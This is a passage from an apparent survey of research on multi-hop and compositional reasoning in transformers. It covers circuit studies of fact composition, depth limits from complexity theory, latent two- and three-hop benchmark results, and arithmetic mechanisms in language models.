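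The need for two copies also explains why the model fails on the withheld facts. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't look up facts stored in the lower ones. Training puts a fact into the upper layers only if the fact serves as a second hop in some training example. If "Bob's mother is Ann" never does, only the lower layers store it, and they have already run by the time "Bob" emerges at layer 5. The model therefore can't combine the two facts, even though it has stored both. Fodor and Pylyshyn would recognise this as a failure of systematicity, though they attributed such failures to links lacking parts, and this one is caused by where the links are.

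Comparison questions support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on people's ages and on statements about who was older, it learned to compare people who had never appeared in a training comparison. The lower layers look up both ages at the same time and the upper layers only compare them, so the model needs only one copy of each fact. In a harder version, the training data left out some people's ages and gave only comparisons with others. The model answered 99.3% of questions about these people correctly, where guessing would give 33%, and had inferred most of the missing ages. Much of the reasoning had happened during training, so the model didn't need to search through a chain of comparisons to answer.

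If separate copies are the problem, sharing weights between layers should help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four, and the model slowly learned to compose the withheld facts too. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues taught 2,000 new facts to models with shared weights that had already learned to compose. The models could immediately use a new fact as the first hop but not as the second, even though the intermediate answer was correct. Storage can't be the whole explanation, because the same weights serve both hops. A likely reason is that the "Bob" an earlier layer computes differs from the "Bob" that appears as an input word, and the new link responds only to the input word.

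He and colleagues also doubt that grokking brings a new way of reasoning. When they included every withheld fact in two-hop training examples, as the first hop in some and the second hop in others, the model composed the facts without the long delay and by the same internal route. This result is useful, but it changes the test, because the model had already practiced composing those facts in training. It fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the mix of data determines how quickly the model learns to generalize. The result was more troubling when the extra examples used the withheld facts only as second hops. Accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the model no longer computed the intermediate person on the way to its answer, so the accuracy curve alone would have wrongly suggested a two-hop circuit.

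### Writing the state down

A transformer can also reuse its early layers by writing out its intermediate results. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied this in tasks of the form

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the next input, sₜ is the state after reading it and F is a fixed rule. Poggio's odd-or-even machine is an example. The model reads a string such as 1101 and an end marker, then writes the state after each digit.

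At every step the model needs the state it has just written and the matching digit, which it has to find. The digits of 1101 are at positions 1 to 4, the marker is at 5 and the written states start at 6. Suppose the model has written "odd" and "even" and is now at position 7. The first layer's head attends to the marker and copies its position, 5. A feed-forward layer computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, and the second layer's head fetches the digit at position 3, which is 0. The last feed-forward layer combines "even" with 0 and produces "even". Cabannes and colleagues call this two-head arrangement an iteration head.

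Two-layer models with one head per layer learned this pattern from strings of up to 32 digits. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers restricted attention to the ideal pattern, and fell almost to chance when they removed either head's part of it. In the most informative test, they took a model that could only copy its input and retrained just the last feed-forward layer. After fewer than 20 passes through the data, the model reached 100% accuracy on odd-or-even counting. The heads find the right digit whatever the task is, and the feed-forward layer contains the rule, much as a conventional program separates a stored table from the general procedure for consulting it.

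The separation has limits. These models learn a vector for each position, so one trained on strings of up to 32 digits has no trained vector for position 100. The iteration head is also only one of several solutions. Cabannes and colleagues found that some models with short vectors attended to every other digit, after the first layer had copied each digit onto its neighbour. Even a one-layer transformer learned to write correct odd-or-even states, using a circuit that can't have been an iteration head. The model must also be able to write the state as a token, since nothing else passes from one step to the next.

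*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) applies the same idea to path-finding in trees, using written steps in place of Brinkmann and colleagues' extra layers. Writing the path from Dee up to Ann takes one look-up per step. To write the path from Ann down to Dee, the model first writes the upward path and then reverses it, so it has to detect when it has reached the root and switch direction. The paper proves that gradient descent can train a transformer to reason this way.

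### A rule over positions

The tree model follows only one kind of link, whereas every prompt in Lake and Baroni's invented languages brings new rules. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced how a small transformer handles these rules. In one of their examples, A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" means "pink blue pink". The task is to work out what "A S B" means. S stands for the colour of the word after it, then the colour of the word before it, then the colour of the word after it again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

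The model has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each has two layers of eight heads. It answered 94% of 2,000 new prompts correctly, using a circuit with three stages:

1. In the worked example, heads mark each colour with the place of its word. Pink belongs to D, in third place, and blue to B, in first place, so "pink blue pink" becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. Other heads mark the colours with the places of their words in the question. Red gets 1 and blue gets 3.
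3. The decoder goes through 3, 1, 3 and picks the colour with the matching mark each time, which gives blue, red, blue.

The places work as variables, because the sequence 3, 1, 3 doesn't specify pink or blue and any colours can fill it. This resembles the separation of roles from fillers in Smolensky's tensors, and Tang and colleagues compare it in general terms with symbolic theories. Each stage is still a set of look-ups by attention heads. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri's 2025 preprint, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, presents the procedure as a short program with a loop, so the same network can be described in terms of associations or as a program.

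To test the circuit, Tang and colleagues swapped the place marks of the two words in the question. As they had predicted, the main output head switched from the correct colour to the other one. Shuffling the marks at random had no such systematic effect. The swap reduced accuracy from 94% to 76%. Accuracy would have fallen further if the model relied only on this circuit, but other heads do similar work, and removing any single head makes little difference. A second model, with more layers and functions of up to five words, reached 96% accuracy and developed the same kinds of heads.

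Tang and colleagues also looked for a function vector that represents S itself. Linear classifiers could not identify S from the model's activity at any position. The model might still encode S in a more complicated way, but the circuit doesn't need that encoding because it gets the rule from the example each time.

The model's accuracy drops to chance if the prompt has "S A B" instead of "A S B", a change that a person would hardly notice. In training, the function symbol always came second. The model therefore has variables for the words that a function applies to, but none for the function's position.

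### How training finds the circuits

Two studies from the summer of 2026 examine when training produces a circuit. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) gave a two-layer transformer sequences that assign numbers to letters and end with a sum to solve. For example, if c = 1, f = 17 and a = 42, then f + 19 is 36. Totals wrap round to 0 at 59. The researchers withheld about 30% of the possible number pairs in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 whenever c was 1. They also kept some letters out of the first place in the sum and others out of the second.

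The model got 99.4% of the withheld sums right, and 99.6% of the sums with letters in new places. Its attention heads find the numbers using a variant of the induction head. They copy each letter to the position of the number after it, and the final token then attends to the numbers whose letters appear in the sum. The feed-forward layer adds the numbers, using the same mechanism whether the sum contains letters or plain numbers. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this layer and gave it numbers directly, it added 99.94% of all pairs correctly.

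The adder can't be a table of memorised sums, since it handles pairs that training never included. It treats each number as an angle on a circle. For numbers n and m, a unit in the layer receives

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where k is how many times the numbers wrap round the circle, and α and β are constants. In the simplified adder that Exoo and colleagues analyse mathematically, the next step is to square the input. Squaring a sum of two cosines, cos A + cos B, produces the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The first part depends only on the total. When the network adds up many units with different values of k, the parts that depend on the total reinforce one another at the right answer.

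This is a difficulty for the strong associationist view, because the model combines look-ups with a calculation that doesn't retrieve a stored pair. Calling the feed-forward layer a memory with wave-shaped keys would stretch "association" to cover almost anything such a layer can compute, and the claim that transformers reason by association would then have little content.

The model learned to add plain numbers during its first 5,000 training steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, it suddenly learned to find the values of letters. Until about step 16,000, it still made errors when one letter appeared in positions where it had never appeared in training. Models generalised to the withheld sums only if they trained on at least a quarter of all pairs and if sums with two letters were at least a fifth as common as sums with none. Exoo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model whose adder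 and first layer already work, one step of gradient descent mainly produces an associative memory that matches each letter with itself. The adder helps the model learn to find the right numbers, because attending to them reduces the error in the sum.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when memorising is a serious alternative. They extend their earlier work on induction heads to a wide class of tasks in which a model has to find and copy tokens from its prompt, including tasks with several hops. Under their assumptions, a network that starts within a certain small set of weight settings stays in that set throughout training. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, 28 numbers describe each setting in the set, and four of them matter most. Three correspond to the parts of an induction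 head, and the fourth to a memory of which token usually follows each token, such as "Turing" after "Alan".

The memorised partners come first. Once they are in place, they already give the right answer in many cases, which leaves no error there for the induction head to learn from. The average gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to a fraction

fᵣ + (1 − fᵣ)fᵥ

of its former size. Here fᵣ is the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and fᵥ is how often a common token has an unusual partner in the text at hand, such as "Baker" after "Alan". If both are 0.1, the fraction is 0.19. If both are 0.01, it is about 0.02, and the induction head forms much later. Repetition works the other way. In a long text, a pair that occurs three times gives about three times the gradient of a pair that occurs once.

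Training favours a general look-up when memorised answers are often wrong. In Wang and colleagues' experiment the memorised answers were all correct, so little error was left to drive further changes in the model, which may be why weight decay mattered so much. Musat and colleagues' proofs cover networks that have orthogonal token vectors, fixed value matrices and no feed-forward layers. They show that training stays within the small set of weight settings once it gets there, but the evidence that ordinary training moves towards that set comes from experiments.

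### From small models to large ones

These experiments refute the claim that a transformer can follow a relational rule only if engineers build variables into it. Gradient descent found look-ups that work on new trees, new sums and newly defined functions, and interventions confirmed that the models use them. But the experimenters had arranged the conditions. The models had enough layers for the number of hops or could write down their steps, the facts were in the prompt or in the layers that needed them, and the training data had enough varied combinations to favor a general solution. Outside those conditions, the same models guessed or failed outright, often after a change that a person who knew the rule would handle easily.

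A large language model is not designed to meet any of these conditions. Its training text rewards thousands of skills at once, along with much plain memorising, and according to Musat and colleagues' analysis, which circuit forms depends on such proportions. They also found that a three-layer model could form any of three induction heads for the same task, depending on its random starting weights, so even in a model this small, the task and architecture were not enough to predict the circuit.

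Some of the puzzles are also encoded in ways that make them easier for the model. Brinkmann and colleagues gave every node two different tokens, one for its role as a parent and one for its role as a child. In English, "Bob" is the same word in both roles, and keeping the roles apart is the problem of variable binding. Wang and colleagues gave each entity a single token in their main experiments. When they split names into two tokens that different entities shared, the model still learned to compose, but it took longer. Names, pronouns and paraphrases in real text vary far more.

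The small models are most useful as a source of precise hypotheses. Someone who suspects that a large model climbs a family tree one parent at a time can now look for a head whose output depends on the grandparent and on nothing else in the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues say that their results don't support any claim about general reasoning in transformers, and only experiments on large models can settle whether those models contain such heads.

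## How many reasoning steps fit in one forward pass

A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps has the same number of layers for a ten-hop question as for a one-hop question. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing model had only enough layers to follow five links, so it had to build longer paths from partial chains. Since 2023, theorists have worked out what a fixed number of layers cannot compute, and experimenters have measured how many hops large language models can complete in a single forward pass. Large models fail on chains far shorter than those the theorems rule out.

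### Wide but shallow circuits

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits made of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, so one gate can compute whether most members of a committee voted yes. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by threshold circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. These circuits can perform many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

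In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer's forward pass fits into TC⁰. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) calls this class "rather weak". Roughly, an attention head compares a query with every key and adds up the values, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of steps. Each layer of the transformer becomes a few layers of gates, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

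*A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) explains that the proof assumes the precision of the network's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. A single number can store the address of a token, but not the whole text. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because Pérez and colleagues' universal transformer needed exact fractions of any length and as many outputs as the computation takes.

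Fixed-depth circuits probably can't evaluate long nested formulas of "and" and "or", or decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Both examples come from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024). The claim that TC⁰ circuits can't do these tasks rests on conjectures that most complexity theorists believed but nobody had proved when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote.

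Merrill and Sabharwal's result also concerns inputs that grow without limit. It implies that any given transformer fails on formulas of some length, but it doesn't give that length. An earlier theorem shows why the length matters. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers can't tell whether a sequence contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Peng and colleagues point out that this limit seems to apply only to unrealistically long inputs, and that other researchers found transformers that do the task reliably for all practical purposes. The limit also depends on the type of attention. According to *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), Hahn's fixed-depth result covers heads that put all their weight on the best match. Heads that average over many tokens can count, which is enough to tell odd from even.

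The 2024 survey treats these theorems as limits on productivity. A longer prompt gives a transformer more memory, like a longer tape in Fodor and Pylyshyn's comparison with a Turing machine, but it does not add sequential steps to a forward pass.

### Two functions in one layer

Peng and colleagues studied a problem much like the grandmother question. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each possible mother, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single attention layer can't answer such questions reliably if

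H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the number of bits in each number.

The proof uses three people who have to answer a question together. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier knows the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so her message has to list everyone's. With n people and n possible professions, the full list takes n log₂ n bits.

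If one attention layer could solve the problem, the three could compute its output together. A head's output is one sum over all the tokens divided by another. Faye can add up the terms for her own tokens and send Xavier only these two partial sums, which take d numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator. At p bits per number, her message for all H heads is H(d + 1)p bits long. If this is less than n log₂ n, at least two different lists of professions produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which list is the true one.

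Suppose a layer has 12 heads that each output 64 numbers of 16 bits. Faye then sends 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. A list of 1,000 professions takes about 10,000 bits, so the theorem doesn't apply. A list of 2,048 takes 22,528 bits, so the layer must get at least 15% of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists.

Composition plays a small part in this argument. Peng and colleagues note that the same argument works for a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. The model computes the last token's query before the layer has moved "Einstein" there. A one-layer model can't form an induction head for the same reason, but a second layer removes the obstacle. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for multiple layers, though they suspect that deeper transformers share the weakness.

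They also give an argument that applies to any number of layers. A program can compute a forward pass with very little memory, because it can recalculate each intermediate number whenever it needs it. A transformer therefore can't do tasks that require more memory in one forward pass once the inputs are large enough. If a conjecture about memory called L ≠ NL is true, one such task is deciding whether any series of legal steps leads from a starting point to a goal. But following a chain of mothers takes little memory. Each person has only one mother, so the program only has to remember the current person and the number of hops left. The argument therefore doesn't limit the chains of look-ups that associationists have in mind.

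### Eight hops in five layers

Sanford and colleagues address those chains directly. In their task, the model has to repeat an induction head's search k times, each time starting from the token it has just found. They prove that a transformer with one head per layer can do this in

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For eight hops, that makes five.

The trick is to double the reach of every look-up. Take a line of descent that runs from Ann through Bob, Cy, Dee, Eve, Flo, Gus and Hal to Ida, and ask for Ida's ancestor eight generations back. The first layer prepares the keys, as a previous-token head does. After that, every person's position stores an ancestor:

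| Layer | Generations back | Stored at Ida | Stored where Ida's position reads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Hal | Gus, at Hal |
| 3 | 2 | Gus | Eve, at Gus |
| 4 | 4 | Eve | Ann, at Eve |
| 5 | 8 | Ann | |

In the third layer, Ida's position reads from Hal's, which already contains Hal's parent, Gus. In the fourth, it reads from Gus's position, which by then contains Gus's grandparent, Eve. The model processes the positions of Hal, Gus and Eve at the same time as Ida's, before anything has established that those people matter. A sixth layer would extend the reach to 16 generations, whereas following one link per layer would take nine layers to reach eight.

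Sanford and colleagues also argue that a much shallower transformer could not solve the task. They show that a group of computers exchanging messages in rounds can imitate a transformer, using a fixed number of rounds per layer. A very shallow solution would let the computers distinguish one large ring of points from two half-sized rings in fewer rounds than experts believe possible. The lower bound depends on that belief and covers only fairly narrow transformers, in which the number of heads multiplied by the width grows more slowly than k.

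Transformers can learn the doubling trick through training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on random strings of 100 letters, with 0 to 16 hops. Models with four layers did well up to four hops, models with five layers up to eight, and models with six layers up to 16. The models' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate steps of the proof. Brinkmann and colleagues' model, by contrast, mostly climbed one link per layer. The training data may explain some of the difference, since Sanford and colleagues mixed hop counts, so their models were also trained on every shorter chain.

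In this task, every hop leads to an earlier place in the string, so each position can attend to the tokens it needs. Ordinary text doesn't guarantee this order. If a text named Hal's parent only after its last mention of Hal, the causal mask would prevent Hal's position from attending to the parent's name.

The doubling trick supports the associationist view, because it consists entirely of look-ups and covers far more hops than a simple chain with the same number of layers. Depth also can't fully explain a large model's failures, because GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for 2⁹⁴ hops by this construction, and for dozens even at one hop per layer.

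### What written steps add

Chain of thought removes the fixed limit, because the longest series of dependent operations grows with the text the model writes. Sanford and colleagues credit Merrill and Sabharwal, among others, with proofs that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine if it writes out enough intermediate tokens. The number of tokens needed grows polynomially with the machine's running time. Like Pérez and colleagues' theorem, these proofs show that suitable weights exist but leave open whether training finds them.

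Writing out intermediate steps can substitute for extra layers, but it is slower. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens for k hops unless it is very wide, whereas a deeper model needs only about log k layers. Peng and colleagues prove a similar theorem, but its constants make it irrelevant in practice. For the 12-head layer above, n would have to exceed 120 million for their proof to cover even one composition.

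*Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a chain of thought of the same length could in principle cover twice as many hops if the model made two hops in each written step instead of one. The number of hops per forward pass therefore still matters for models that write out their reasoning.

### Keeping track of moving objects

Another sequential problem is tracking where each cup ends up after many shuffles, as in a shell game. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on such shuffles of three or five objects. The five-object version is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which includes evaluating nested formulas, so a fixed number of layers probably can't solve it for sequences of every length.

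One of the solutions they found is called the "associative algorithm", after the property in algebra rather than the association of ideas. An operation is associative if grouping doesn't change the result, as in (2 + 3) + 4 = 2 + (3 + 4). Combining shuffles is associative too. To find the effect of four shuffles a, b, c and d, a network can combine a with b and c with d in one layer, then combine the two results in the next. Each added layer doubles the number of shuffles the network can combine, so seven layers are enough for 100.

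Li and colleagues mostly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a million sequences of 100 shuffles. To see which algorithm it used, they ran the model on a sequence with a different first shuffle, then restored the original activations for the start of the sequence at one layer. The number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if the model used the doubling algorithm. They found no sign that any model followed the shuffles one at a time.

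Other models took a shortcut. They first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used doubling for the rest. Models with this shortcut generally did worse on long sequences. Sometimes the order of the training data alone decided which of the two algorithms a model learned. Li and colleagues caution that a model using either algorithm should show the signs they tested for, but showing those signs doesn't prove that a model uses it.

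Accuracy fell steeply on sequences much longer than those in training. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, which could in principle cover 4,096 shuffles if the number combined doubled at each layer, so depth doesn't explain the drop. The models had learned something less general than the algorithm used to describe them.

The middle layers store the effect of a sequence of shuffles on any starting arrangement, such as "swap the first two cups", whatever the cups contain. This is awkward for both sides of the dispute. The stored effect looks more like a rule with variables than a link between two items, but the network could still combine two such effects by looking up the result in a table. Three objects have six possible arrangements, so the table would need 36 entries. Five objects have 120, so it would need 14,400.

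### Texas, between Dallas and Austin

Testing a large language model on two-hop questions is harder, because it may produce the right answer without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. A model could find the year and then the host, or it could output "United States" because that name often appears near Johansson's. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

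Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. That success is strong evidence of two genuine hops, since no text had linked the invented subject to the answer.

Researchers have also looked for the intermediate answer inside the network. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) summarises work that found that earlier layers identify this answer and later layers use it for the second hop. This order can cause failures. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), research such as *Hopping Too Late* (Eden Biran and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model often retrieves the intermediate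 answer correctly, but its higher layers then don't use it. If "Texas" emerges only after the layers that could look up its capital, the model has both facts and still can't answer.

In the best-known intervention, from 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they replaced the model's feed-forward layers with components that imitate them using a small number of interpretable features. Features for Texas became active and, together with features for saying a capital, led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

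A stored link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento, so the model must have used the state to find the capital. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) raises the question of whether models break such prompts into single hops or store the combined relation as one. The model used separate hops for at least this prompt.

The experiment is less informative about attention heads. The simplified model used the attention patterns from the original prompt, so the analysis traced which features influenced which others but didn't explain why the heads attended where they did. The step from Texas to Austin could be an association stored in a feed-forward layer, which would fit the associationist view but would not be a chain of attention heads.

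### How many hops models manage

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2026) uses questions built from facts that are unlikely to appear together. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall 37 and then find the winner for 1937, without writing anything in between.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
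|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround that might have allowed some hidden reasoning.

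The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Gemini scored 34% on three hops with this filler and 18% without it. The filler gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel without adding information or layers, so one would expect it to help a wide, shallow circuit.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models chain facts from memory with how well they chain facts stated in the prompt. It used chains of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and counted a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. Three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every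 two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Kimi, the best of the three, answered 81% correctly at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six.

A second test in *ImplicitHop* also gave the facts in the prompt, but the results were very different. The prompt listed the links of a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the model had to name a point exactly two links from a given start. The same three models were almost perfect at naming a direct neighbour, but they correctly named a point two links away only 9 to 40% of the time. By a rough calculation, a random choice would be right about one time in seven.

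The kind of link may account for much of the gap. Each link in the Wikidata chains has a relation and a direction, such as "director of", so each hop has one correct result. The links in the random network have neither, so a second hop can lead back to the start or to another neighbour, and the model has to exclude both. A chain of such links between Ann, Bob and Cy would pose the same problem. The models' success therefore depends on relations in the prompt that specify what each look-up should retrieve.

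Two-hop ability also seems to need a lot of training. In *Physics of Language Models*, it barely appeared even in the largest runs, which trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It mostly vanished when the prompt included 500 extra tokens of background text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without written steps improves as pretraining makes a model better at predicting text. Models newer than Gemini 3 Pro may therefore manage longer chains than Greenblatt found.

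### Which predictions held

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to compose facts without chain of thought, and set two test questions for 2026. The first was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 got it right in all 128 attempts. The second was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

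Greenblatt concludes that Gao was wrong, which is fair for these two questions. But a model can look up 92 and 76 at the same time, so the sum doesn't require a chain of lookups. On larger sets of similar questions, Gemini answered 89% of the sums correctly, but only 36% when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Opus 4.5 dropped from 86% to 7%. Models have improved much more at parallel recall than at recall that depends on an earlier result.

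Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper transformers also can't compose functions reliably. Later results count against this for short chains in the prompt, which is the case their theorem describes. Their expectation that performance would get worse as chains get longer is better supported. Performance still declines in every model that Detkov and colleagues tested, although the decline begins long before a model could have run out of layers.

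### Giving both hops the same form

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures when models answer from memory. They repeated Wang, Yue and colleagues' set-up, which trained a small transformer on invented facts, but separated cases where the withheld fact was the first hop from cases where it was the second. With enough training, the model learned to use a withheld fact as the first hop, but it never learned to use one as the second.

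The model fails these questions because, when it learns a single fact such as "Bob's mother is Ann", the lower layers already find Ann and the upper layers only have to pass the answer on. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that a linear map describes the upper layers' work almost perfectly on single facts, but not on two-hop questions. When they trained the upper layers on the withheld facts as internal vectors, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially.

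A simpler remedy, which Wang and colleagues had used, is to share weights between the lower and upper layers, so that the model in effect runs the same layers twice. In this looped transformer, accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact was withheld from two-hop training, and to 84% when both facts were. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. The vectors for "Bob" as an intermediate result and "Bob" as an input word had almost no similarity in the ordinary model, but a similarity of 0.81 (out of 1) in the looped one.

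*DiscoLoop* (2026) found looping less effective by itself. Its looped model learned to combine facts but was far from perfect on facts that had never appeared in two-hop training. Adjusting the vector for the intermediate answer nearly closed the gap without further training. The model already had the facts and could look them up, but the first look-up produced its result in a form that the second could not use well.

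This remedy resembles the symbol systems Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, in which "Bob" is the same expression wherever it occurs. An associationist can answer that a shared form is just what lets the output of one look-up match the key of the next. Both descriptions fit, and the looped model supports the intermediate position that associations combine reliably once training has given them something like a common symbol.

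Looping may already be in commercial use. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A transformer that loops a set number of times still has a fixed depth, so Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem applies to it too. For the theorem not to apply, a model would have to run more passes on longer problems.

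## General rules or many partial shortcuts in large models

Running the same layers twice helps only if they contain a procedure general enough to repeat. A large model that answers correctly may use one procedure that works for any input, or add up many narrow ones that each work for some inputs. It can also do both at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the model answered the prompt about Dallas using a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

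### Multiplication and puzzles in 2023

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested OpenAI's models of the time on tasks with many dependent steps, including long multiplication and puzzles that give clues about who lives in which house. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. On larger problems, accuracy fell to almost zero.

Lack of training did not explain the failures. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, after which it was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the working did not help with larger problems. Much longer training, which cost $90,000, also did not produce the late generalisation that researchers had seen in small transformers.

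Dziri and colleagues proposed that the models match familiar pieces of a computation and join them. They drew each problem as a graph of intermediate results and counted how often each piece appeared in the training data. Pieces from problems the model got right appeared there much more often than pieces from problems it got wrong. The model also used surface patterns. The product 347 × 286 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42, and its first digit depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers, so a model can get the first and last digits right without doing the steps in between. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from their training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written working.

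This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations, and problems made of common pieces may be easier for other reasons.

They also argued that errors must pile up. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a model that has gone wrong gets back to the right result with probability at most c per step. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

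sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

and the upper limit falls towards c/(c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, the limit is 9%. If c is 9%, the limit is 90%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that a model recovers only by luck, so that c is much smaller than ε. That was reasonable for models that never went back over their work, but newer models often check and redo their written steps, and language models have since solved Olympiad problems. The mathematics is still correct, but its main assumption no longer fits. The accuracy figures are also out of date, since they describe models from 2023.

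### Three accounts of addition

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look directly for the procedure it uses. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for problems such as 226 − 68 in four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. They found a circuit that accounts for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer.

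About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, are enough for any one operation. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these, which they call heuristics. The model answers 158 because many neurons each raise that number's score a little. The researchers describe this "bag of heuristics" as something between an algorithm and a memorised table.

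To test the account, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the type, and by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The model had enough heuristics for the problems it got wrong, but together they supported the correct answer too weakly.

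Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe what looks like a single algorithm. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined. In their account, a model represents the number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first entry places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them on a circle that takes T steps to go round, as in Exoo and colleagues' small adder. The model adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the circles give:

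| Steps in circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
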